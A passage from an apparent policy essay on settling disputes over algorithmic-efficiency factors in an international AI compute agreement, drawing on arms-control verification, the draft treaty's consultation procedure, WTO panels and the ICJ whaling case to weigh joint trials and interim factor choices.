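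If each team tried ten settings at each of the three sizes, it would need about 1.1×10^24 FLOP. That would cost about $1.1 million at MIRI's estimate and take 1,000 H100 chips roughly two weeks. Observers could keep the code and intermediate copies of the models, then rerun randomly chosen parts of the training to confirm that nobody had altered the results. Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare already include rerunning declared training to check it.

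Secrets would be harder to protect than in 1988. An inspector can measure an explosion without seeing the bomb's design, but A's team could not tune a method properly without learning a lot about it. B could supply the method as sealed software and let A change only settings such as the learning rate and model size, but A might then miss an improvement that required changing the code. If both states trusted it, a team from neutral countries could see everything and do the tuning instead.

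Suppose the trial finds a gain of 3.0 at 10^21 effective FLOP, 3.7 at 10^22 and 4.6 at 10^23. This would explain much of the dispute, because B's figure of 3 would be right for small runs and A could be right about large ones. If the gain keeps growing at the same rate, it reaches 8.0 at a ceiling of 4×10^25, as A's case requires. If the growth stops at 10^23, the correct factor is 4.6.

The trial would therefore narrow the range from 3–8 to about 4.6–8, assuming the gain did not shrink at larger scales. A further pair of runs at 10^24 would cost a little over $1 million, not counting any extra tuning. A gain of 5.7 would support A's extrapolation, and a gain of 4.6 would support the view that the gain had stopped growing. Some uncertainty would remain, because the ceiling is 40 times higher than the scale of these runs. The Joint Verification Experiment did not have this problem, because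 its explosions were close to the 150-kiloton limit and a test of that size was lawful and routine.

More laboratories would help only with some errors. Van der Vink and Paine give a formula for combining several independent methods that are each accurate to within the same factor K:

Combined uncertainty factor = K^(1/√n)

Here n is the number of methods. Averaging three methods that are each accurate to within a factor of 2 gives a result accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. Averaging reduces random errors, such as luck in individual training runs. It does not reduce an error that all the laboratories share, such as a wrong rule for extending the curve, just as averaging more seismic stations could not have corrected the Nevada formula.

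A joint trial also could not show whether B had withheld a better version of the method, or determine which benchmarks should count.

### From consultation to court

Most disputes should end before anyone trains a model. Article XI of MIRI's draft agreement (Scher et al.) begins with a consultation. A state with a concern notifies the other state, the Director-General and the Executive Council. The other state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, allows ten days. Five days would be enough to hand over existing trial records or explain why a developer chose a particular entry in the table.

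If the concern remains, the Executive Council can ask the technical body for more documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. It can also order a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, and the site must open within 24 hours. If it finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "protective actions", which in the draft range from sabotage to military strikes. The drafters chose short deadlines in the hope that states would wait for a ruling before taking such action themselves.

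This procedure would handle a contested factor poorly because it is designed to establish whether someone broke the rules, and two states can disagree about a number in good faith. Either of the council's two initial members, the United States and China, could also block a finding against itself. Article XI has no equivalent to the Chemical Weapons Convention's provision encouraging states to take suitable disputes to the International Court of Justice.

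A developer might also want to contest its own factor without involving its government. Article 52(2) of the EU's AI Act offers a template. A company whose model passes the compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that despite this the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission rejects the argument if the company does not support it well enough. A developer could similarly argue that its version of a technique saves less compute than the official entry assumes. The burden of proof would be on the developer, which has the evidence. In the EU, a company can challenge a rejection in court, but the Commission's decision normally stays in force until the court rules.

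A measurement dispute would next go to the joint trial. If the two states disagreed about what the results meant, an independent panel could interpret them. World Trade Organization (WTO) panels do something similar when governments disagree about food safety. The panellists, typically trade specialists, consult both sides when choosing scientists to question.

The WTO's long dispute over hormones in beef suggests that experts who helped to set an AI method's factor should not judge a challenge to it. The United States and Canada challenged a European ban on meat from hormone-treated cattle in 1996, and won in 1998 because Europe had not based the ban on an adequate risk assessment. In a later round, the WTO's Appellate Body overturned a panel's findings partly because two of the scientists advising the panel had helped to write the international assessments that Europe disputed.

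The other difficulty is the standard of review. The Appellate Body held in 2008 that a panel should ask whether coherent reasoning and respectable science support a government's assessment, not whether the assessment is correct. This standard lets governments choose different levels of caution, but it would not settle a factor, because respectable science might support both 3 and 8, and the table needs one number. A treaty would have to instruct the panel to choose a value and give its reasons.

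The panel could also use final-offer arbitration, in which each side submits a number and the panel must choose one of them. American baseball uses this method for some salary disputes. If B expected the panel to favour something near 5, insisting on 3 would risk the panel choosing A's figure instead. The method encourages reasonable claims, but it can leave the panel having to choose between two wrong numbers.

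The parties would have to decide disputes about values, such as how much weight coding tests should have. In disputes about measurements, they could let the panel's number stand unless they voted to replace it. The WTO goes further. If nobody appeals a panel's report, the WTO adopts it unless every member present, including the winner, agrees to reject it, so one state cannot block the ruling by itself.

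A court would be the last resort, and it would be better at judging procedure than efficiency. In 2010 Australia asked the International Court of Justice to stop Japan's Antarctic whaling, which Japan described as scientific research. The judges heard scientists from both sides and ruled against Japan in 2014. They asked whether the programme's design was reasonable for its stated aims, without trying to settle what good science was. The case took nearly four years. If AI methods became three times as efficient each year, they would become more than 60 times as efficient in that time.

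A court or arbitrator could still decide whether the panel had followed the rules, whether an expert had a conflict of interest, or what an entry in the table meant. The agreement would also have to prevent a state from disabling that court or arbitrator. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses before a WTO panel can now keep the ruling from becoming final by appealing to a body that has no members.

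If an AI agreement set strict deadlines, all the steps short of a court case could take about four months: five days for clarification, 60 for the joint trial, 30 for the panel and 30 for any vote.

### Which factor applies until the ruling?

Four months is long enough to train a frontier model, so the parties would need an interim value. In the example, they could use A's figure of 8, B's figure of 3 or the geometric mean, the square root of 3 × 8, which is about 4.9. Under a ceiling of 4×10^25 effective FLOP, the choice has these effects on B's developers:

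| Interim factor | Raw FLOP allowed | True effective FLOP if the gain is 3 | True effective FLOP if the gain is 8 | Who has to prove its case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.0×10^24 | 1.5×10^25 | 4.0×10^25 | B |
| 4.9 | 8.2×10^24 | 2.4×10^25 | 6.5×10^25 | Both |
| 3 | 1.3×10^25 | 4.0×10^25 | 1.07×10^26 | A |

Using the lower value would put the burden of proof on A, which has the least access to evidence. B could delay the trial, withhold its code and finish a run worth 2.7 times the ceiling, which a later ruling for A could not undo.

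Using the higher value during the dispute puts the burden of proof on B, whose developers know the method, have the trial records, and would want a quick ruling. If B turned out to be right, they would have spent a few months limited to less than half the compute they were entitled to, but they could start a larger run afterwards. But A could slow a competitor just by claiming a high factor. If A claimed a factor of 50, B's limit would fall to 8×10^23 raw FLOP.

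The geometric mean treats the two possible errors equally. B's largest run would be too small by a factor of about 1.6 if the true gain were 3, and too large by the same factor if it were 8. This equal treatment is questionable, because a run that is too large does lasting harm, while one that is too small mostly wastes time and money. The geometric mean also encourages both sides to exaggerate. A could raise the interim factor from 4.9 to 7.7 by claiming 20 instead of 8, and B could lower it to 3.5 by claiming 1.5 instead of 3.

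The higher value therefore seems the best choice, if the agreement limits what a challenger can claim. A should have to submit its own experiments, and the interim factor should not exceed what they support. A's figure would lapse if A missed a deadline or refused to take part in the joint trial, but the higher value would stay if B caused the delay. The agreement could also make a challenger whose claim proved far too high pay for the trial and part of the cost of the developer's idle chips. The 1990 protocol divided costs on a similar principle. The country that wanted to measure a test paid for most of the work, but the country that had chosen an unusual layout paid for the reference test.

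Once the joint trial or the panel produced a better estimate, that estimate would replace the interim one. If the panel settled on 4.6, for example, B's limit would rise from 5×10^24 to 8.7×10^24 raw FLOP.

An interim factor should limit future runs without turning past ones into violations. Suppose B's developers had already used 10^25 raw FLOP in a run when the official factor was 3. At a factor of 8, that run would count as twice the ceiling, but it would be a mistake to treat this as proof of a violation, because the 8 would be only A's claim. The American government made this mistake with Soviet tests when it used the results of a correction designed to avoid underestimates as evidence of cheating. To prove a violation, A should have to show that B's developers knew the correct factor was higher or had hidden evidence of it.
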